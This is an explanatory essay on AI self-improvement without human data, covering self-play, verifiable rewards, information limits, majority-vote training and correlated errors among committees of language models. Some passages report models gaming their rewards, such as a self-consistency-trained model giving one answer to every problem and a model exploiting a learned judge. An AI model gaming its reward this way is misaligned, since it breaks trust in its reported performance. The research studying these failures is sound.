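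The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. Its reward for setting an exercise depends on *r*, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r = 0 \text{ or } r = 1\\ 1-r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An exercise that the model solves in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves in four of eight earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues write that exercises of moderate difficulty earn the most, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest ones that the model still sometimes solves. As the model improves, familiar exercises earn less, so it has to invent harder ones.

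The team trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that specialises in code. Its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of this size and kind, which was trained on 57,000 human-written problems, scored 1.8 points lower. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the exercises were about code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

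The "zero" in the title refers only to the exercises, since Qwen2.5 had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The same training brought the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5 to an average of about 46.8. Alibaba's fine-tuned version of that model scores 46.7, so self-play did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning from this starting point. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 3.2 points from self-play, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

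Later work shows that this kind of loop is fragile. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied a loop in which one role, the setter, writes Python functions and another, the solver, predicts their output. A gate runs the code to decide which exercises enter the training set. When the gate was switched off, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever rewards the two roles received. Giving the setter access to true answers even sped up the collapse if the solver's reward came only from the solver itself. The same thing happened with a tiny artificial language, so quirks of Python do not explain it.

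Accurate rewards do not guarantee stable training either. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Lin in which a model was trained to write code with a real pass-or-fail test as its reward. Its success rate rose and then fell within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and two standard methods of limiting how far a model changes did not prevent this. The checker was sound, so the failure must have come from the way the model learned.

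Newer systems go beyond short programs. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks that can involve several applications, and it checks whether the applications end up in the right state. It trains without human-written tasks or demonstrations, but people still had to build the applications.

### Whether checked rewards add abilities

Absolute Zero is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree on whether this teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

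In an influential 2025 study, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they came from and allowed both many attempts at each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the result. Training often raised success at the first attempt, but it did not widen the range of problems the models could solve in many attempts, and sometimes it narrowed that range. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* at each attempt,

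$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model might solve problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it might solve A in 90% of attempts and never solve B. Its average first-attempt success rate would rise from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems like B, which the base model rarely solves but can solve with enough attempts. If the model attempts B eight times, all eight attempts fail 85% of the time. When they do, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about how to solve B. Training on problems like A also changes the model and may make it even less likely to solve B.

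A checker also doesn't preserve variety among right answers. Zenil's α, the share of real data, includes outputs that an outside verifier has accepted. This definition is too broad in one respect, because accepted answers may all be right without being samples from the real distribution. If a problem has two valid proofs, the checker accepts both, and a model that learns from a limited number of accepted proofs can drift toward using only one. Yi and colleagues cite a similar result by Ferbach and colleagues, in which selection by a reward function maximises the reward but eventually destroys diversity.

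*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, on the other side, that models learn to combine simpler tasks they can already do, and so solve problems that the base model could not. If a base model got each step of a 30-step problem right half the time, it would solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its success at each step to 95%, it would solve the long one 21% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice nobody could have found the full solution by sampling from it.

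In this example, the two sides differ mainly over how rare a solution can be before it counts as new. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so in the strictest sense training only makes existing possibilities more likely. Self-improvement depends on whether the gains can build on one another. If a model learns to solve 10-step problems reliably, it can solve some 30-step problems in the next round. That would be progress even if each round only made rare successes common. But the loss of rare solutions that Yue and colleagues observed works against this progress, because the next round may need those solutions.

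The curriculum study proposes a test that can settle individual cases. If a trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve. The study argues that a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare a model for harder ones, can do this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the question as debated. It noted that base models already check their own work and backtrack from dead ends, and that they catch up with their trained versions given enough attempts. According to its subtitle, training adds "a few decisions the base model would not make".

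### Fields without a perfect checker

Most of what people want from language models is harder to check than code or proofs. In an early version of the paper, Zenil argued that AlphaZero's success does not carry over to open-ended fields, because it depends on a "perfect, infinite-precision ground truth signal" that no verifier can give for language or the physical world. Zenil wrote that a learned model used as the verifier will collapse just as the generator does, and that the generator will learn to exploit a fixed substitute, such as a program that looks for certain phrases.

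A self-improvement loop does not need a perfect checker. Feng and colleagues' transformer improved even with a checker that passed many wrong answers, and tests of computer code are useful for training even though they regularly miss bugs. A learned verifier could collapse if developers kept retraining it on the generator's outputs, but if they leave it unchanged, its errors stay the same.

The warning about exploitation has more support. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a model was trained against a learned judge. The quality of the model's answers rose at first and then fell, even as the judge's scores kept rising. This resembles the example in the table, where the best estimate came after one round. An imperfect checker can therefore improve a model, but developers need to know when to stop training or replace the checker. To find that point, they need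 a better measure, such as an expert review of a small sample, so the loop still depends on an outside signal.

Chen and colleagues rank checkers from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that run code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. The more reliable checkers cover fewer tasks. The researchers describe the link between reliable checkers and greater progress as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

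SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals that expert reviewers scored for soundness, shows how far learned judges fall short in one open-ended field. All twelve leading models tested were too optimistic about the proposals. By Yi and colleagues' reasoning, a loop that used such a judge to choose its training data would move toward proposals the judge considers sound, including many that are unsound.

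Developers can still check parts of open-ended work. For example, a program can rerun the calculations in a scientific report, even if it can't assess whether the research question is interesting. For tasks such as creative writing, researchers have tried rewards that need no outside verifier, but Chen and colleagues find that none is nearly as reliable as running code. *G-Zero* (2026), which develops such a method for open-ended text, warns that unfiltered training on generated text risks model collapse.

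## Whether a model can improve with no outside signal

Without an outside checker, a model would have to improve by its own judgement. An early version of Zenil's paper contains a short argument that this is impossible, since a model that learns from its predecessor's output cannot know more about the world than the predecessor did. Yet since 2025 several teams have raised models' test scores, in one case roughly doubling them, by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. These gains are compatible with the argument because a test score does not measure how much a model knows about the world.

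### The data-processing inequality

The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that also limits a closed committee. The theorem concerns mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose Ann watches a fair coin land and tells Ben the result, but misreports it a tenth of the time. Her report carries about 0.53 bits of information on the coin. If Ben passes the report on to Carla but reverses it at random a tenth of the time, Carla's version carries about 0.32 bits. Nothing Ben does with the report can give Carla more than the 0.53 bits he received.

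In general, if *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Zenil took *X* to be the real distribution, *Y* the current model and *Z* its successor. A successor trained only on the current model's text then cannot contain more information about the real distribution than the current model does, and it cannot recover what the current model has lost. Zenil concluded that in a closed loop "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible".

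*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the limit more carefully. Its version tracks the model's parameters and lets the new parameters depend on both the old ones and the generated text. The limit holds if generation and training use no information about the target beyond what the old parameters contain, and if any random choices in either step are independent of the target.

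Self-training experiments often break this condition by bringing in outside information. Human-written problems, even without their answers, show which skills matter and what a sensible question looks like. Using a few known answers to decide when to stop training also adds information. A larger weakness of the argument is that mutual information takes no account of computation, so a fact counts as known even if working it out would take a million years.

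### Knowledge that takes computation

In the September revision, Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden mark. Suppose that someone puts a mark at random in one of 8 positions on a strip of paper. The whole strip carries 3 bits about the mark's position. A reader with time to inspect only 4 positions finds the mark half the time and gains all 3 bits. The other half of the time, the mark could be in any of the 4 remaining positions, so the reader has gained only 1 bit. The average is 2 bits. With *n* positions and *b* inspections, it is

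$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

Six inspections yield 2.75 bits on average. Seven yield all 3, because if the mark is in none of those seven positions, it must be in the last one. The strip stays the same throughout. The inequality limits the reader to 3 bits, but how close the reader gets to that limit depends on how much work the reader can do.

Mathematics is an extreme case. The product of 37 and 48 is always 1,776, so there is no uncertainty about it in the information-theoretic sense, and a model's mutual information with it is zero however well the model multiplies. The inequality places no limit on how much a model can improve at arithmetic on its own. A model might get the product wrong when it answers at once, but right when it first works out 37 × 50 and then subtracts 37 × 2. If it trains on the answers it reached slowly, its successor may give them at once. This differs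 from pure self-imitation, which leaves a model unchanged, because the slow answers have a different distribution from the quick ones.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that takes computation into account. They look for the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and a dataset within a limit on computing time. The length of the model's part is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from the data. The rest of the description covers what still looks random to that learner.

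A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training-loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits to 2 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. On coin flips the loss never falls below what guessing would give, and on a single word repeated forever it falls almost immediately, so both have an epiplexity near zero.

This measure helps explain AlphaZero. The game's rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by classical measures the trained network contains hardly any more information than a short program. Yet the network is large and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues also discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and shapes emerge that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computation could simulate every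 cell without using the shapes, but a limited observer does better by learning how the shapes behave, and so may learn more structure than the rules contain.

Finzi and colleagues use cases like the Game of Life, where a simulator produces data that the learner cannot yet predict, to dispute the idea that training a model to predict text is "merely distribution matching". This is compatible with Zenil and colleagues' thesis that distribution matching in a closed loop doesn't reliably improve a system, because a language model that simply samples from itself already has the distribution of the text it produces. Computation can help self-training only if producing or choosing the training answers takes more of it than the successor will later use to give them.

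Extra computation doesn't guarantee useful knowledge. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long string, but an observer with limited computing power cannot distinguish that string from coin flips and so can learn nothing from it. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not ensure success on any particular task. For example, a detailed and consistent history of France could contain plenty of structure and still be false.

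### Searching for short programs

Zenil would use the extra computation to search for short programs that could have generated the data. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a model that only reproduces observed frequencies will never produce 10, but a program that prints successive even numbers will. If such a program is right, it can restore rare cases that a finite sample missed.

The search gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one millionth. Nobody can compute the total over all programs, so in practice the search covers programs *p* of at most *L* bits that produce the data *x* within *T* steps:

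$$m_{L,T}(x) = \sum_{\substack{|p|\le L\\ p \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } T \text{ steps}}} 2^{-|p|}$$

Raising either limit can only add programs. For short strings, Zenil's preferred method approximates these weights by running many tiny programs and counting how often each output appears. A companion method splits longer data into blocks and combines the estimates.

In an early version of the paper, Zenil claimed that this search escapes the data-processing inequality because the next model depends on a list of all possible programs as well as on the previous model, and because the preference for short programs brings in outside information. On this argument, a system could stay close to the truth even as its share of real data went to zero.

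But the list of programs would be the same in any world, so it carries no information about ours. The preference for short programs is an assumption, which speeds up learning when it is right but otherwise misleads. For example, a learner that sees 2, 4, 6 and 8 would prefer the formula 2*n*, but would predict the wrong next value if the numbers came from 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), which gives 34. Zenil also argued, correctly, that a program resists drift because it can't change by a tiny amount as a network's parameters can, but this is equally true of a wrong program.

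Zenil and colleagues have since withdrawn the claim, and now describe these methods as "not exceptions to information conservation". They list four ways in which the search can fail:

- The programming language may have no concise description of the right mechanism.
- The right program may be too long or too slow for the search to reach.
- Several programs may fit the data equally well.
- The search may overlook the right program or test it badly.

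They therefore want evidence from outside the system to test whatever the search proposes.

They also tested whether more searching helps when the data stays fixed. The test used the same 48 hidden rules as their experiment on closed loops. Each method saw the first 16 digits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. The search methods considered the benchmark's rules that fitted those 16 digits, and the team gradually raised the maximum length of a rule's description from 4 to 26 bits. At the highest limit, the results were as follows:

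| Method | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Sequences continued perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 54.4% | 0% |
| Context-tree predictor | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Predictor based on digit counts | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Search, weights from estimated complexity of blocks | 64.3% | 27.1% |
| Search, weights from program length | 65.4% | 10.4% |
| Search, weights from another complexity estimate | 71.7% | 37.5% |
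| Search, equal weights | 74.8% | 16.7% |

The search methods became more accurate as the limit rose, although they saw no new digits. This supports the claim that computation can draw more out of fixed data, but it doesn't support a preference for short programs, because the most accurate method gave the same weight to every rule that fit the data. The version that weighted rules by program length continued five sequences perfectly, while the simple predictor based on digit counts continued six.

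The comparison with the Transformer is also unfair. The designers gave the search methods a great deal of knowledge by supplying a list that always included the right rule, while the Transformer had to learn from 16 digits alone. Its loss on the next digit averaged 6.89. Always giving zero and one equal chances would have given a loss of at most 1, so the Transformer must often have assigned a high probability to the wrong digit. A fairer test would first train the network on many sequences from the same families of rules. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that this Transformer does not represent a leading language model.

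### The gap between solving and checking

A language model can also spend more computation on a problem, without any list of rules, by writing several answers and choosing among them. This helps only if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song and colleagues call this difference the generation–verification gap and study it in *Mind the Gap* (2024).

A model can filter its own answers by keeping only the ones it approves, and the gap is the accuracy gained by this filtering. If half of its answers are right, and it approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, then 60% of the answers it keeps are right, a gap of 10 points.

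Not every model has a useful gap, and how a model checks answers can matter more than its size. Song and colleagues measured the gap for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. When the models judged answers with a quick multiple-choice verdict, the relative gap was −1.6% with 0.5 billion parameters, 7.5% with 7 billion, −6.1% with 14 billion and 4.6% with 72 billion. A negative gap means the model's choices made the results worse. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the gap was about zero for the smallest model and between 1% and 2.5% for the others.

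The gap also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and may make it worse. Models do somewhat better when they revisit explicit requirements, such as a word limit. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less reliably. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that the gains from Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts, level off after a few rounds.

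When a model trains on the answers it approves, the gap tends to close. Suppose the model in the example learns to write only answers it would approve. It is now right 60% of the time, but it approves everything it writes, so another round of checking removes none of the 40% that are wrong. Sun and colleagues later modelled self-improvement in terms of such a gap. If the solver gets better while the checker stays the same, the total gain cannot exceed the initial gap. Improvement could continue only if training also made the model a better checker, and training on approved answers doesn't directly teach it to check.

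### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Huang and colleagues call this kind of training sharpening. They define it as any process that shifts a model toward responses it scores more highly. The score can be the probability of the whole response. They suggest that models have "hidden knowledge", meaning that a model's scores are often a good guide to quality, but finding a high-scoring response takes a lot of computation.

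For example, a model might start a solution with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten different answers, so each has a probability of 6%. After B, it reaches the same answer nine times out of ten, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. A program that always took the most probable next step would choose A and never find the most probable answer. Sampling a few dozen complete solutions would reveal it. The trainer can then train the model to give that answer immediately, without more sampling.

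With no outside signal, the model's accuracy on this question can rise from 36% to nearly 100% if its most common answer is right. If that answer is wrong, the model becomes confidently wrong. The gain across all questions therefore depends on how often the model's most common answer is right.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model's most common answer is right and comes up half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the right one comes up a fifth of the time. The model's accuracy is 38%. If it learns always to give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there. The model also loses the right answers it sometimes gave to the other 40 questions, as can happen with checked rewards.

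A model can sometimes pass this ceiling, because training on one question can change the answers it gives most often to others. A model that learns to make fewer sign errors on easy questions may start to give the right answer most often on harder ones. Another round of training could then improve it further. But training can also reinforce an error on one question and make it more common on others.

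### Majority votes as rewards

The best-known way to sharpen a model is to train it toward its own most common answers. In TTRL, a method from Zuo and colleagues, a model answers each question several times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with that answer and 0 if it does not. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof treats each question separately, so it does not account for how training on one question affects the answers to others.

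In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The team trained it separately on three collections of problems: 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past years of the American AIME contest, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They then tested it on newer contest problems.

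The model's peak score was about double its score before training, whichever dataset it was trained on. With MATH and the AIME problems, it did about as well as a model rewarded according to the true answers. With DAPO, it reached three quarters of the score that training with the true answers eventually produced.

On DAPO, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with true answers continued to improve slowly. The same thing happened on MATH when training lasted more than two passes through the problems. As the score fell, agreement among the model's answers suddenly rose, because the model had started to write nearly random text and then give the same final answer to almost every problem.

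A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can receive the full reward by answering 7 to every problem, though it would receive almost none if its answers were checked against the true ones. This is worse than sharpening, which would have preserved the right answers that the model already favoured. Shafayat and colleagues point out that such a model is an optimal solution to the task they set, and that training should be expected to find it if giving the same answer every time is easier to learn than mathematics.

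They recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to help choose when. The set doesn't have to supply much outside information, since choosing the best of 16 saved versions of a model takes at most 4 bits.

Later experiments suggest that lasting success is rare. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested votes and a reward called self-certainty, which is high when a model concentrates its probability on few tokens. Under prolonged training, every model failed with one or both rewards, though Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was a partial exception. It remained stable on mathematics when trained with votes, but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. The general-purpose model of the same size failed on science questions with both rewards. This pattern fits the idea of sharpening, because a model specialised in mathematics is more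 likely to favour right answers in that subject.

The type of reward also affects what the model loses. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), rewards for confidence concentrate a model's probability on very few tokens, which changes its performance on other tasks such as coding. When a model trained on majority votes collapsed, its performance on those tasks stayed about the same. It still wrote mostly orderly reasoning but put a consistent wrong answer in the box at the end. Shafayat and colleagues' model lost its reasoning too, so the damage from votes varies.

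Even the early gains may not all come from the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites studies in which models improved with spurious rewards, or because they had already seen test material. In such cases, training would have brought out abilities the model already had from its original training, and the votes would have done little to identify them. The paper says the conditions under which training without answers works are still unsettled.

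### When the model also writes the questions

In all these experiments people wrote the problems. R-Zero, a method from Huang and colleagues, comes closer to a closed loop. One copy of a model, the Questioner, writes problems, and another, the Solver, answers each of them several times. The most common answer again stands in for the truth. If a share *p* of the Solver's answers agree with it, the Questioner's reward is

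$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble one another. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, because such a problem is hard for the Solver but probably within reach. Unfortunately, a vote on which half of the answers disagree is also less trustworthy than a near-unanimous one. The method therefore steers the Solver toward problems on which its own verdict is unreliable.

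Even so, in tests by Wang and colleagues, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.6% to 48.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks. It raised the 8-billion-parameter version's score from 49.3% to 54.7%. Absolute Zero, which uses Python to find the right answers, reached only 46.5% and 52.7%. But Absolute Zero trains on coding problems, so this does not show that voting identifies right answers more reliably than Python does.

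Wang and colleagues also continued training the smaller model for 15 rounds with R-Zero and five other methods. All six runs improved, levelled off and then declined. On a mathematics test, R-Zero peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and fell to 44.3% by round 15. The worst decline, from 43.0% to 28.9%, was in a simple loop that compared the Solver's answers with the true ones, so self-judgement cannot be the only cause of the declines.

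In that loop the model's solutions became less varied. The team sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems. Between the peak in round 4 and the last round, the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4, and the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from 75% to 56%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling settings that cut off improbable outputs. Sumit and colleagues had also found that such settings reduce the entropy of a model's answers.

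To detect the end of useful training, Wang and colleagues ask how surprising each round's text is to a small language model trained on the previous round's text. Their measure is

$$C_t = \text{average loss on round } t - \text{average loss on round } t-1$$

where both losses come from the small model. If the two rounds have the same distribution, *C* is zero. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, *C* equals the KL divergence between the rounds plus the change in entropy. The team stops training when *C* stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

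In all six runs, *C* fell below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The rule would have stopped the runs at an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after 15 rounds and 47.2% at the best round. A trainer can therefore sometimes find a good stopping point without known answers, although the team used known answers to show that the threshold works.

But the rule measures novelty, not correctness. After its collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote nearly random text, which the small model would probably predict poorly, so *C* could rise just when training should stop. The rule is better suited to a loop whose outputs have started to repeat.

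Zhang, Yuan and Zhang are more hopeful, suggesting that a system could sustain its own improvement if it could simulate its own workings and change them. They draw an analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's view that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. They construct a self-improving program of this kind in theory, but find no evidence that current language models meet the requirement. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, so a system with complete knowledge of its own workings would still have the problem of judging its changes.

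Wang and colleagues had more immediate success with new questions from outside. After their version of the loop stalled, they selected problems from public mathematics collections and discarded the solutions. The model answered the problems and trained on its own answers. Its average on the seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. The loop had therefore stalled partly for lack of new problems, and the model could still learn from its own answers once people supplied more problems.

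## Whether different models correct or share one another's mistakes

R-Zero treated a single model's most common answer as correct, so it could not correct mistakes that the model made consistently. A vote among several different models might correct them, provided that the models make different mistakes. Developers use committees of models to vote on answers, to judge other models' outputs and to supply training data, and a committee that does well at one of these can do badly at another. A mistake that would spoil only one answer in a vote is passed on to the next model when it is in the training data, and that model may then be part of the next committee.

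### The effective number of voters

Suppose that *M* models make errors with the same variance, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging *M* unrelated errors divides their variance by *M*. Averaging correlated errors divides it only by

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

If n voters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of voters is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Nine voters with an error correlation of 0.4 therefore count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1. Nine more such voters would raise the figure to only 2.3, and no number of them could raise it above 1/ρ, or 2.5. If the correlation were 0.1, nine voters would count as five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the same formula from the variance in the number of correct votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that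 the formula is exact only if all the voters' errors have equal variance.

The formula describes how much a committee's vote fluctuates, not how often the vote is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a very large committee answering yes-or-no questions gets wrong exactly those questions that a typical member is more likely to get wrong than right. Consider two committees whose members are right 70% of the time on average. In the first, members are right 85% of the time on half the questions and 55% of the time on the rest. In the second, they are right 77.5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. The error correlation is about 0.11 in both cases, so neither committee can count as more than about nine independent voters. But with enough members, the first committee's majority is right on nearly every question, because a typical member is more likely to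 be right than wrong even on the harder half. The second committee's majority is right on only 80%, because adding members does not help on questions that most members get wrong.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

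Part of this agreement in models' errors may come from the tests. A misleading option can lead otherwise dissimilar models to the same wrong answer, and a mistake in the answer key causes models that answer correctly to be marked wrong together. As models improve on ordinary questions, misleading and wrongly marked questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

Questions without answer options avoid the first of these problems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so their estimates bunched toward about a million. Even with this shared trend removed,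 two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Doubtful entries in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 different models would count as fewer than two independent voters.

In the exploratory test by Zenil and colleagues, too, models from different families departed from the reference class in partly the same direction.

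Three recent studies allow an estimate of how much it helps to choose models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on classifying the relation between pairs of sentences. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, and then 67, on standard benchmarks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on assessing true and false claims. Its figures below come from probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. The last column gives 1/ρ, the maximum number of independent voters that models from different families could be equivalent to, however many are used.

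| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Most effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Mixed benchmarks (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| True and false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 3.8 |

The errors of models from different families are only slightly more independent than those of models from the same family. In Kohli's study, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors, with a correlation of 0.60.

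### Voting on answers

A majority vote can correct many of the mistakes individual models make and still be less accurate than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. The team concludes that voting does not help. But the vote beat the models' average of about 75% and all but four of the individual models, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know in advance which model was best.

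The vote did no better because the models' errors overlapped. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively "knows" the answers.

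Chen shows how much answer options affect whether models all fail on the same question. For every one of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and the models had to write their own answers, 10 of 79 questions got no correct answer from any model. A panel of five models graded these answers, so the graders' shared mistakes may have affected the result.

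A vote among models can't be right on a question that they all get wrong, and the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how many such questions there are. Suppose that three models are each wrong half the time, and that every pair has an error correlation of zero. If the three err independently, they are all wrong on an eighth of the questions. But with the same error rates and pairwise correlations, the errors could instead fall so that either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, and then all three are wrong on a quarter. If either none or exactly two are wrong on every question, which is also possible, they are never all wrong.

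On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 of 330 problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Some of these failures are probably not real. The automatic grader may have rejected some right answers, since the best model scored only 83.6%, while leading models had scored well above 90% on MATH-500 since early 2025.

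Whether a majority vote is more accurate than the best model in the group depends largely on how similar the models are in accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible committees of three from the 15 models in the first part of the study. On average, a committee's majority vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than its best member on the mixed benchmarks and 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Among models of roughly similar accuracy, answers from three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

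Other attempts to exploit diversity have had similarly modest results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared committees of five models selected for diversity with otherwise similar committees. Over seven benchmarks, majority votes gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions for the diverse committees and 15.4 for the others, when both answered the same number of questions. When four of the five members had to agree, the figures were 5.0 and 5.1, with no clear difference between them. Diversity seems to have removed some errors supported by a bare majority, but hardly any shared by nearly all members.

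On the Fermi questions, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams that each used copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

In a debate, models read one another's answers, revise their own and usually vote at the end. In *Debate or Vote*, cited by Fortuna and Bertalanič, Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the reported gains from debate to the vote rather than the exchange of answers, and argue that debate alone does not raise the expected share of right answers.

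Debate can give worse answers than an immediate majority vote. Suppose that six of ten models answer 56 to 7 × 8 and four answer 54. In each round, every model adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member. The expected share of right answers stays at 60%, as it did when a single model trained on samples of its own output. Eventually all ten agree, on 56 in 60% of debates and on 54 in the other 40%. A majority vote before the first round would have given 56 every time.

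Real models may do better if they can recognise a good argument. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that three copies of a model did better after two rounds of debate than with a majority vote, for all four models tested and on all three kinds of mathematics problem. Microsoft's Phi-3 went from 47.2% with a vote to 53.4% with debate on competition problems, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went from 41.8% to 52.6% on grade-school problems.

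But debate also gives each model a second attempt, so comparing it with a vote doesn't separate the benefit of trying again from that of reading other answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič separated the two. On the Fermi questions, models that revised their estimates without seeing any others improved at least as much as models that debated. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93% but reduced the members' shared error by only about 1%, so their growing agreement was a poor sign of accuracy.

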